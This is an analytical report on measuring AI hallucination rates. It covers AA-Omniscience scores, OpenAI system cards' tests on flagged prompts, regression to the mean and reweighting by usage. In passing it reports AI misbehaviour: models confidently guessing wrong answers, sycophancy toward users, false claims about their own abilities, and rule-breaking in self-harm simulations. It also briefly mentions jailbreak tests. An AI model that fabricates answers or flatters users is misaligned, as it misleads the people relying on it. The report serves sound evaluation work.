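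The hallucination rate of OpenAI's larger models on AA-Omniscience rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis announced that Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol. The conditional rate is not misleading here, because the two models' accuracy differed by only four points. Using the estimate of 62% for Astra's accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 39% of all questions wrongly and Astra about 19%, which is also about half.

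Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 moved the other way. It scored seven points above its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the benchmark, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

### What the rate is good for

Artificial Analysis has a sound reason for publishing a conditional rate. When it launched the benchmark, it argued that counting only correct answers encourages models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Kalai and colleagues make the same argument using the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. The model might be right if it guesses a date at random, but it is certain to score zero if it admits it doesn't know.

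Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how often they give users wrong answers. In April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 50% and, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, a net score of 33. These figures imply it answered about 55% of the questions correctly, almost as many as GPT-5.5, but only about 22% wrongly, compared with GPT-5.5's 37%. The two models had similar knowledge, but Gemini was less likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one, which is what the hallucination rate measures.

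It isolates that behavior imperfectly, though. Each model's rate covers only the questions that model failed to get right. The third that Fable 5.1 missed is presumably harder than the five-sixths that Claude 4.5 Haiku missed, so the two rates don't show how the models would behave on the same unknown questions. A wrong answer also isn't always a guess, since a model may have learned something false. Some answers are marked wrong because of their format. Under the grading instructions in Jackson and colleagues' paper, for example, "1.5" is incorrect for a software version whose full number is 1.5.0.

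A model can also get a low rate by refusing nearly everything. On Artificial Analysis's earlier leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, which probably declined almost every question it couldn't answer. That low rate doesn't make it a useful reference, so readers need to consider accuracy alongside the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis combines the two in its overall ranking of models, giving accuracy twice the weight.

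### An OpenAI employee's defense of GPT-5.5

After GPT-5.5's 86% drew criticism, an OpenAI employee replied on Hacker News, a technology forum, with defenses they openly described as biased. The first was that the test has no web search, whereas OpenAI trains its models to search in ChatGPT and its other products. This is correct, and a strong reason not to apply the 86% to ChatGPT. Google's figures for Gemini 3 working alone show about three times as many errors as Oumi found in AI Overviews, which suggests how much search can help. But the employee gave no rate with search on, and said only that they were curious what it would be. Jackson and colleagues also argue that a model with a poor sense of what it knows may fail to search when it should. If so, search would help least on the questions where the model is wrongly confident.

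The employee also objected that the benchmark gives no credit for hedging, as when a model answers but says it is unsure. The grading rules only partly support this. In one of their examples, a response disclaims knowledge of who proposed a thought experiment, then suggests two philosophers, one of them correct, and is graded as not attempted. A clearly hedged guess therefore doesn't raise the hallucination rate, but it doesn't earn credit for the right name either. A milder hedge, such as "I think it's X", could be graded as an answer or as not attempted, because the rules reserve "not attempted" for refusals, explicit statements of ignorance and requests for more information. The instruction to give just the answer also discourages hedging. The test therefore can't show how well a model expresses degrees of confidence, though the prompt did describe an easy way to avoid a penalty.

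A related complaint was that models do better if they ask clarifying questions, even if they would hallucinate once they had the clarification. The rules do work this way, since a response that asks for more context counts as not attempted. The makers tried to remove ambiguous questions, which should leave few good reasons to ask for clarification. Neither they nor the employee reported how often models asked, so the effect on the rankings is unknown.

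GPT-5.5's accuracy, which the employee also cited, was the highest at the time. That is a limited defense, because GPT-5.5 was about two percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in correct answers and about 15 points higher in wrong ones.

The employee sensibly advises people to check anything important whether the rate is 30% or 70%, but the difference still matters. When a model abstains, the reader knows where to start checking, whereas a confident wrong answer looks like a right one. More wrong answers also give the reader more chances to miss one.

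The employee also reported steady improvement from GPT-5.2 through GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT prompts that had previously caused hallucinations. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 14 points on AA-Omniscience, mostly because of broader knowledge, and that hallucination improved only modestly. These improvements are compatible with the 86%, because a model can make fewer errors than its predecessor on both sets of prompts and still guess most of the time when it lacks the answer.

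## ChatGPT: representative prompts and prompts users had flagged

OpenAI's 2025 system cards gave factual error rates for prompts representative of what ChatGPT users send. Its 2026 cards gave them for harder sets, including conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. The 2025 figures estimate the error rate in ordinary use, but the 2026 figures are elicited rates, measured on prompts likely to produce errors, so the two years' figures aren't directly comparable.

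### GPT-5 on ordinary ChatGPT prompts

For the August 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI ran its models on representative ChatGPT prompts with web browsing on. Another language model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each response and looked for major and minor errors.

GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of responses. These rates were far below those of o3, the reasoning model it replaced, which were 12.7% and 22.0% in OpenAI's chart. GPT-5 Thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 averaged 7.7, so the lower rates didn't come from saying much less.

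But most questions in ChatGPT went to a faster version of GPT-5, which did less well than GPT-5 Thinking. It made errors in 9.6% of its claims, and 11.6% of its responses contained a major error, compared with 12.9% and 20.6% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. It also made about a sixth fewer claims per response, which would have lowered the share of responses with a major error even if its accuracy had stayed the same. If each model were weighted by its share of traffic, the share for ChatGPT as a whole would probably have been closer to 11.6% than to the 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking.

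All of these figures depend on the grading model. OpenAI asked people to assess claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

The 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing which claims people checked. If they had checked a random sample of GPT-5 Thinking's claims and flagged no more errors than the grader, which flagged 4.5%, the two could have disagreed on at most 9% of claims. They disagreed on 25%, so the sample probably contained many more errors than GPT-5 Thinking's ordinary output, perhaps because it included weaker models. In that case, the agreement figure shows how the grader handles doubtful claims, but not how accurate the 4.5% is.

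### Public benchmarks with lower rates

A public benchmark can also have a lower error rate than ordinary use. The GPT-5 card includes results on LongFact, where models answer questions about a person, place or concept in detail, and FActScore, where they write biographies of notable people. OpenAI had o3 list the claims in each response and check them online in batches of ten. With browsing on, GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 0.7% and 0.8% of claims on the two parts of LongFact and 1.0% on FActScore, according to OpenAI's chart. These rates are less than a quarter of the 4.5% on ChatGPT prompts.

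Browsing explains only part of the low rates. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, GPT-5 Thinking's rate in biographies rises to 3.7%, which is still below its rate on ChatGPT prompts with browsing on. A more likely explanation is that a model describing a famous person can choose facts it is likely to get right, but doesn't have that choice when a user asks about a particular tax rule. The different grading methods may also account for some of the gap.

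### A second score for the same model

In December 2025, OpenAI used representative prompts again in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Lyubimova, writing for the website Aigazine, reported the rates from the card's charts, including new rates for GPT-5 Thinking.

| Model | Date of card | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
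|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2025 | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | August 2025 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, faster version | August 2025 | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two cards, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level rate fell to a quarter of its August value, while its response-level rate rose by half. Lyubimova's figures are secondhand, but two of them match other reports. In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI reported that 91.2% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers with search were free of errors, which leaves the same 8.8%. Mashable reported the same 5.8% for GPT-5.2 with web access in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025).

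OpenAI cautions in the card that figures for older models may vary slightly because it tests their latest versions, but that would not normally explain a fourfold change. In August, GPT-5 Thinking made about seven and a half claims per response. If that was still true in December, an error rate of 1.1% would mean about eight wrong claims per 100 responses. For 7.3 of those responses to contain a major error, nearly every wrong claim would have to be major and in a different response. More likely, the responses had become longer, or OpenAI had changed the prompts or how its grader counted claims.

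The change can make comparisons between cards misleading. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 when OpenAI tested the two together, even though its 5.8% is higher than GPT-5's original 4.8%. The change also affects the comparison with public benchmarks. GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level rate on ChatGPT prompts is 1.1%, close to its rates on LongFact and FActScore, so those benchmarks may not understate errors in ordinary use by nearly as much as the August card implied.

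Mashable's article also omits the denominator when it gives "average hallucination" rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. These are almost certainly shares of responses with browsing off, because OpenAI's announcement reports that 87.3% of GPT-5.1's answers without search were free of errors. A reader could easily take them for shares of claims, which would make GPT-5.2 appear more than ten times as error-prone as it was with browsing on.

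OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in five areas, including law, finance and current events. This appears to be a share of claims. If so, several percent of responses could still contain an error, because a response can contain many claims.

To measure the hallucination rate in ordinary use, a test needs ordinary settings as well as representative prompts. For the figures in its announcement, OpenAI set the models to their maximum reasoning effort, which most people don't use for most questions.

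### Conversations that users had flagged

The system cards for the next models gave no comparable hallucination rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has no factual hallucination test among its baseline safety evaluations. OpenAI used representative prompts in that card, but to look for disallowed content and deception.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) introduced a test using ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 respond. The card calls these conversations "especially hallucination-prone cases, not a representative slice of all production traffic".

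OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. Taken literally, the first figure means at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since GPT-5.5's share can't exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead have meant that wrong claims became 23% less common.

OpenAI attributes the gap between the two figures to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response. Suppose the older model makes ten claims per response and gets 10% of them wrong. If errors are independent, about 65% of its responses contain at least one. If the newer model's error rate is 7.7%, which is 23% lower, but it makes 12.5 claims per response, about 63% of its responses contain an error, a relative fall of 3%.

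In this example, the newer model is more useful to someone collecting facts, because it gives about 11.5 correct claims per response instead of nine, but it is barely more useful to someone who needs the entire answer to be right.

OpenAI again used flagged conversations to test GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model that became ChatGPT's default. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI found that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance.

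In August 2026 OpenAI updated the models in ChatGPT to new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, uses three sets of prompts:

- **Factuality-heavy:** prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts.
- **User-flagged:** conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors.
- **High-stakes:** difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

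Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

OpenAI states that the values "do not reflect production prevalence" and that it chose the prompts to show where the model is most likely to hallucinate. This warning applies to all three sets, but the factuality-heavy one is closer to ordinary use than the others. That set leaves out conversations that involve few facts, such as requests for a poem, so its error rate may be more informative than an average over all ChatGPT conversations for someone who mostly asks factual questions.

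OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, went back to testing only on conversations in which users had flagged an error. It measures whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI says the error rates on these conversations should be much higher than the true rates in production.

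The flagged conversations probably include few of the errors that users believed, because a user has to notice an error before flagging it. Some of the flagged answers may also have been correct.

### When testers select past failures

Choosing prompts because a model failed on them creates another problem, which affects both the rates and comparisons between models. Suppose each of 200 prompts has a 50% chance of producing an error every time any model answers it. An old model answers each prompt once and gets 100 wrong, and its developer keeps those 100 as a test.

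The old model's recorded error rate on the test is 100%. If it answers the same prompts again, it will get about 50 wrong, and so will a new model that is no better. Comparing the new model's answers with the old model's recorded ones will therefore make errors appear to have halved, although nothing has improved. This is regression to the mean, in which a result selected for being extreme tends to be less extreme the next time.

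Rerunning the old model solves the problem in this example. OpenAI probably does that, since it says its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models. But a rerun can't remove all of the bias, because some errors recur.

Suppose two models each have false information about ten topics out of 100, and only one of those topics is the same for both. If a tester builds a test from the ten topics the first model gets wrong, the first model will fail on all ten, however often the tester repeats the questions, and the second will fail on one. The second model will appear to be wrong a tenth as often as the first, even though both are wrong on 10% of all topics. A test built from the second model's failures would give the opposite result.

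The size of this bias in OpenAI's comparisons depends on which models produced the flagged conversations. If many came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test favored Astra. If they all came from models older than both, neither was at a direct disadvantage, although Sol might have shared more of the older models' mistakes than Astra did. OpenAI doesn't specify the models, referring only to users of "our prior models".

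Astra's measure of repeated errors is more likely to overstate improvement than its measure of any error. An earlier model made every flagged error at least once, so almost any change to the model will make some of them disappear. A model that replaces a flagged error with a different one improves on the first measure but not on the second.

OpenAI acknowledges the same effect elsewhere in the Astra card. One safety test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, and OpenAI says this was expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

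Other evidence suggests that much of Astra's improvement in factual accuracy is real. Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience also fell by about half between Sol and Astra. Artificial Analysis wrote the original questions for that test in 2025, before either model existed, so it couldn't have chosen them from Sol's failures.

Humanity's First Exam shows that a test built from failures isn't necessarily hard for every model. Kelly and colleagues based its questions on ones that some model had already answered wrongly, yet the best five models got about 97% of the exam's questions right on a single try. A question that one model gets wrong may be easy for a stronger model or one with different weaknesses.

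The average for those five fell to about 86% when they had to be right consistently, partly because requiring several correct answers lowers the score even if the error rate per question stays the same. A model with a 97% chance of answering each of four related questions correctly has only an 88.5% chance of getting all four right if its errors are independent. The 86% could therefore reflect a small risk of error spread over many questions, rather than models that always fail on one question in seven. The lower figure may still be more useful to someone who relies on a model for the same task every day.

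### Why OpenAI tests on hard prompts

OpenAI says in the August card that it uses hard prompt sets because they provide a sensitive signal for research and focus on cases where errors have harmed users or could have especially serious consequences.

A strong reason to test on hard prompts is that far fewer are needed to detect an improvement. Suppose a new model halves the error rate from 1% to 0.5% of responses. A tester would need about 4,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate falls from 40% to 20% on a hard set, about 80 prompts per model are enough. The smaller test takes much less work, since a grader has to check every response claim by claim.

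Grading mistakes also distort the measured error rate less on a hard set of prompts. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of correct claims as errors, a true error rate of 0.5% will appear to be about 1.5%, three times the actual rate. A true rate of 40% will appear to be 40.6%.

The second reason is also sound, because an average over all conversations counts a wrong drug dose and a wrong film release date equally, and the prompts with the most serious consequences may be too rare to affect it. Testing medical, legal and financial prompts separately reveals those errors. Flagged conversations also have the advantage of being real requests that people cared enough about to report.

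OpenAI could still also publish a factual error rate for ordinary ChatGPT prompts as a whole, as it did twice in 2025. The cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, the August version of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't give one. OpenAI's 2025 figures told users more about factual errors than Google's published rate for real AI Overviews, which covers only policy violations. However, those figures describe models that OpenAI has since replaced.

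### Relative gains and absolute rates

In its 2026 cards, OpenAI plots results in charts but describes the gains in relative terms, and people tend to repeat the relative figures. A 60% reduction could mean that the share of faulty responses fell from 50% to 20%, or from 5% to 2%. A user deciding whether to check every answer needs to know which case applies.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 was more informative because it gave both the relative reduction and the underlying rates. When the models could search, responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, falling from 8.8% to 6.1% of responses, or 27 fewer per thousand. Without search, they fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%, or seven fewer per thousand.

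The size of GPT-5.2's improvement also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. By Lyubimova's figures, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on these prompts with browsing on, so GPT-5.2's rate of 5.8% was about a third lower than GPT-5.1's but only a fifth lower than GPT-5's.

A relative gain on hard prompts may or may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's system cards contain one encouraging case and one discouraging one, both from tests of behavior other than hallucination. The encouraging case is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily. On a fixed set of prompts, the faster GPT-5 model's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by a similar amount, 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

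According to the August 2026 card, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages in simulated conversations about self-harm broke OpenAI's rules, three times the 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. Given this difference, readers can't assume that a 60% reduction on flagged conversations holds for users in general.

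OpenAI has sometimes offered a rough way to convert results on hard prompts into estimates for ordinary use. The GPT-5.2 card includes a test for biased answers that uses prompts chosen to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic. OpenAI divides each model's result by ten to estimate bias in typical use. Using the same factor for every model is crude, but it gives readers some idea of how common the problem is in ordinary use, which the hallucination results on flagged conversations do not.

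### GPT-6 Astra's 4.2%

An absolute rate is not much help either if nobody outside the company knows what the test measured. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The Next Web (2026) reported these scores simply as the models' hallucination rates.

The 4.2% may measure something entirely different from the earlier ChatGPT figures, although it is close to GPT-5 Thinking's original rates of 4.5% and 4.8%. OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment and doesn't describe the prompts. The same announcement mentions a "capability-hallucination" test, on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own abilities. The ratio of 12.2% to 4.2% is also about three. If the two tests are the same, the 4.2% covers false statements such as claiming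 to have a tool the model lacks, and has little to do with errors about history or medicine.

The figure also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the first copies on September 3, 2% later that day, and 4.2% again when the article appeared on September 4. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate.

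A few percentage points is a large difference when the rate is 4.2%. The change made Astra's advantage over Sol look like a 79% reduction instead of 66%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details about the benchmark, not even the number of test items. If there were 500, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be 11 answers.

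## Reweighting a hard test by how often people ask each kind of question

Reweighting adjusts the results for each kind of prompt by how often people send it, whereas OpenAI applies the same correction to every prompt on the test when it divides its bias results by ten. The reweighted result depends mostly on the model's error rate on ordinary prompts, but hard tests contain few of them.

### A worked example

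The test and usage shares in this example are invented. The test has 1,000 prompts: 700 ask for obscure facts, 200 contain a false premise and 100 are ordinary requests. The model makes errors on 210, 80 and 1 of these, respectively, or 291 in all, so its error rate on the test is 29.1%. In real use, 3% of prompts ask for obscure facts, 1% contain a false premise and 96% are ordinary requests.

| Kind of prompt | Error rate | Share of test | Points added to test rate | Share of use | Points added to usage rate |
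|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | 30% | 70% | 21.0 | 3% | 0.90 |
| False premises | 40% | 20% | 8.0 | 1% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary requests | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Total | | 100% | 29.1 | 100% | 2.26 |

The usage rate is 2.26%, about a thirteenth of the headline rate, although the model and its answers are the same. Ordinary requests account for one of the 291 errors on the test but 42% of the errors in use. A developer who worked only on the two hard kinds of request could therefore remove at most 58% of the errors users encounter.

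Reweighting can also raise a rate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* recommends the same calculation for benchmarks, with weights taken from usage logs, and argues that benchmarks tend to make models look too reliable. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters long, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the longer span, so the span they are on is 6.8 meters long on average. In the paper's basic model, a benchmark that counts every region of knowledge equally shows half the average error that users encounter.

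That result depends on people asking most about the subjects the model knows least about. For factual questions the opposite is more likely, because people ask a lot about subjects that the training text covers well. But the correction can raise or lower the estimate. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong less often in biographies than on ChatGPT prompts, so an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use based on the biographies would have been too low.

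### Importance weights and effective sample size

The same calculation works prompt by prompt. Each prompt gets an importance weight, which is its kind's share of use divided by its kind's share of the test. If wᵢ is the weight of prompt i, and yᵢ is 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

estimated usage rate = Σ wᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ.

In the example, each obscure-fact prompt has a weight of 0.03 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.043, each false-premise prompt 0.05, and each ordinary request 9.6. The weights add up to 1,000 and the weighted errors to 22.6, which again gives an error rate of 2.26%. These weights reflect only frequency, so an error in a legal filing counts the same as one in a pub quiz.

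One ordinary request counts as much as 224 obscure-fact prompts, which means that most of the testers' work has little effect on the result. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size here is 1,000² ÷ 9,218, or about 108. The 1,000 prompts give roughly as much information about ordinary use as 108 prompts drawn at random from it. If the test had the same mix of questions as ordinary use, every weight would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 1,000.

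The formula uses the weights but not the error rates, so 108 is a rule of thumb. Calculating the uncertainty from the error rates in the table gives the equivalent of about 240 random prompts. This figure is higher because the test measures error rates on the two hard kinds more precisely than a random sample, which would contain only a few prompts of each. But the calculation assumes that the 1% error rate on ordinary requests is accurate, and that rate is based on a single error.

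### One error in 100

With one error in 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is 0.03% to 5.4%. Even if the rates for the other two kinds of question are exactly right, the error rate in ordinary use could be anywhere from 1.3% to 6.5%.

A single answer to an ordinary request can change the estimate considerably. The estimated usage rate would be 1.3% with no errors on these requests and 3.2% with two, whereas one more error on an obscure fact would raise it by only 0.004 percentage points. Grading mistakes on ordinary requests matter far more than the headline rate would suggest, since marking one correct answer as an error would also bring the estimate to 3.2%.

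The remedy is to add ordinary prompts. If the test had 1,000 of them and the model got ten wrong, the interval for ordinary requests would narrow to between 0.5% and 1.8%, and the usage rate would be between about 1.8% and 3.1%. Adding 10,000 obscure questions instead would make almost no difference. A tester limited to 1,000 prompts would get the most precise usage rate from about 840 ordinary requests, 120 obscure facts and 40 false premises. That mix would be much worse for detecting improvements on difficult prompts, which is OpenAI's purpose.

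### Data on what people ask

Usage shares have to come from records of real use, which AI companies hold. The best-known published figures are in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI researchers and academic economists. They used an automated system to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, about 1.1 million according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of the conversations.

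OpenAI has since turned this research into a regular data release called Signals. The October 2026 version covers a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026) analyzed the files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* and found large changes in what people ask for.

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
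| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

About one message in five is a request for information, according to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). Reweighting a test today with the July 2024 shares would give programming and math questions almost three times the weight they should have.

Usage also changes from day to day. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal conversations made up around 35% of Claude use on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If a model hallucinates more often on tax questions than on others, its hallucination rate in ordinary use will be higher in mid-April even though the model hasn't changed.

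These shares describe only the products and people in the sample. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers personal accounts. It excludes business accounts, the coding agent Codex, anyone under 18, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. A law firm that wants to know how often its own staff will receive wrong answers would do better to sort a few hundred of its own prompts by kind of question.

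### Topics and difficulty

Topic shares are available for reweighting, but each topic mixes easy and hard questions. In the classifier instructions that OpenAI publishes with the Signals data, the label for specific information covers facts that people would typically find on websites. One example is a question about Marie Curie's main contributions to science, which a current model is unlikely to get wrong. SimpleQA's harder question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 would get the same label. None of the labels records how obscure a fact is or whether a question rests on a false assumption.

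Suppose requests for specific information make up 20% of use. In real conversations, 95% of these questions are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 5% are hard, with a 30% error rate. The topic's true error rate is then 2.45%, which adds about 0.5 percentage points to the overall error rate in ordinary use. On a test where half the questions on the topic are hard, the error rate is 15.5%. Reweighting that test by topic would add 3.1 points to the estimated overall rate, more than six times the true contribution, even though the 20% share is correct.

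Dividing topics more finely helps only if the new categories separate easy questions from hard ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) describes data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, but an activity such as developing marketing content still includes both easy and hard questions. Anthropic's June report has a closer measure of difficulty, the estimated years of education needed to understand each prompt. Prompts that lead to academic papers average more than 16 years, and those that lead to recipes average fewer than ten. But a prompt can be easy to understand and still hard to answer correctly, as when DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in its own name.

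Getting shares like the 3%, 1% and 96% in the example requires sorting logged prompts by features that predict errors. Small classification mistakes have a large effect on the estimated shares of rare kinds. Suppose a classifier finds every false-premise prompt but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. The false-premise share would then appear to be about 3% instead of 1%, and the estimated hallucination rate in ordinary use would rise from 2.26% to about 3.0%.

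Even if every prompt is sorted correctly, prompts of a given kind may be harder on the test than in ordinary use. SimpleQA's trainers screened out questions that models could answer, which users don't do. If the invented model made errors on 10% of the obscure questions users ask, instead of 30%, its error rate in ordinary use would be 1.66%.

The ordinary requests on a test may be easier than the ones users send. Testers tend to write clear prompts that contain everything the model needs, while users may paste in half a contract or refer to something from twenty messages earlier. If the model's real error rate on ordinary requests were 3%, its usage rate would be 4.2%, nearly twice the estimate. A reweighted rate is therefore not a safe upper limit, even if the original test was hard.

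### Kinds of prompt missing from the test

If a test has no prompts of some kind, reweighting can't supply them. The weight would be that kind's share of use divided by zero, and there are no answers to apply it to. The most a tester can do without further assumptions is to calculate limits. If the missing kind has share m of real use, and the reweighted error rate on everything else is r, then the usage rate lies between

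(1 − m) × r and (1 − m) × r + m.

The lower limit applies if the model is always right on the missing kind of question, and the upper limit if it is always wrong. Images and other media made up 8.8% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026. If the invented test represented everything except those, the usage rate could be from 2.1% to 10.9%. The true range is probably narrower, since many of these messages ask for a picture and involve few factual claims. Others ask the model to read a sign or a chart, and a text-only test doesn't measure how often it misreads one.

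The size of the gap depends on where users live. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that media accounted for 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Language creates a much larger gap. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English. Results from an English-only test provide no evidence that the model makes errors equally often in Arabic.

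Any detailed list of tasks will also be longer than most tests. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, so a test with 1,000 prompts can't include an example of each. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in that report and 19% in February, according to a later report (Anthropic, 2026). Testers can avoid empty categories by merging tasks into broader groups, but broader groups are more likely to mix easy and hard prompts.

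### The linking assumption

Each of these problems is an example of a more general one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) describes it for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful. Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, argues that such tests can support some claims about a model and that it is possible to calculate which.

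Part of Kaur's paper compares test prompts with real ones. Kaur took all 520 prompts in AdvBench and all 400 in HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, and drew 9,089 opening messages at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Kaur measured the similarity between prompts both by the words they share and by a small language model's representation of their meaning.

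| Comparison | Similarity by wording | Similarity by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real messages | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to real messages. That ratio overstates the evidence, because prompts in a narrow set are always more similar to each other than to those in a varied set. Kaur doesn't report how similar the real messages are to each other. If that figure were also about 0.05, the low similarity between the benchmarks and real messages might mostly reflect how varied real messages are.

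Two other measures, which compare whole collections instead of pairs of prompts, also showed a separation between the benchmarks and the real messages. But on these measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real messages. This result fits Kaur's conclusion that agreement between the two benchmarks wouldn't reveal much about ordinary use, but it is harder to reconcile with Kaur's description of them as partially redundant.

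The paper's main argument about real use doesn't depend on these measurements. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to only one type of request. If that type is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use, the model will pass the test and still cause harm almost every time someone uses it. So a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless the tester also makes what Kaur calls a linking assumption, which connects the test prompts to the prompts in real use.

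Reweighting assumes that every kind of prompt in use appears on the test, and that the model fails equally often on each kind in both places. This is a strong assumption, and a weaker one can sometimes be enough to limit how high the usage rate could be. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as on the test, the usage rate can't be more than ten times the test rate. A true test rate of 0.1% would then guarantee a usage rate of 1% or less, but a rate of 29.1% would set no limit, because ten times that is more than 100%.

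### From harmful requests to hallucinations

Kaur's argument about linking assumptions applies to hallucinations because it applies to any failure that a tester can count. It also works in reverse, so a high elicited rate puts no lower limit on the usage rate, since people may almost never send the prompts that cause the errors.

The similarity figures don't apply to hallucination, because AdvBench and HarmBench contain requests for harmful help, not tests of factual knowledge. Someone could compare SimpleQA with real messages in the same way, but similarity of wording or meaning is a poor guide to difficulty. A question about who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921 closely resembles the one about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, but a model is far more likely to answer it correctly.

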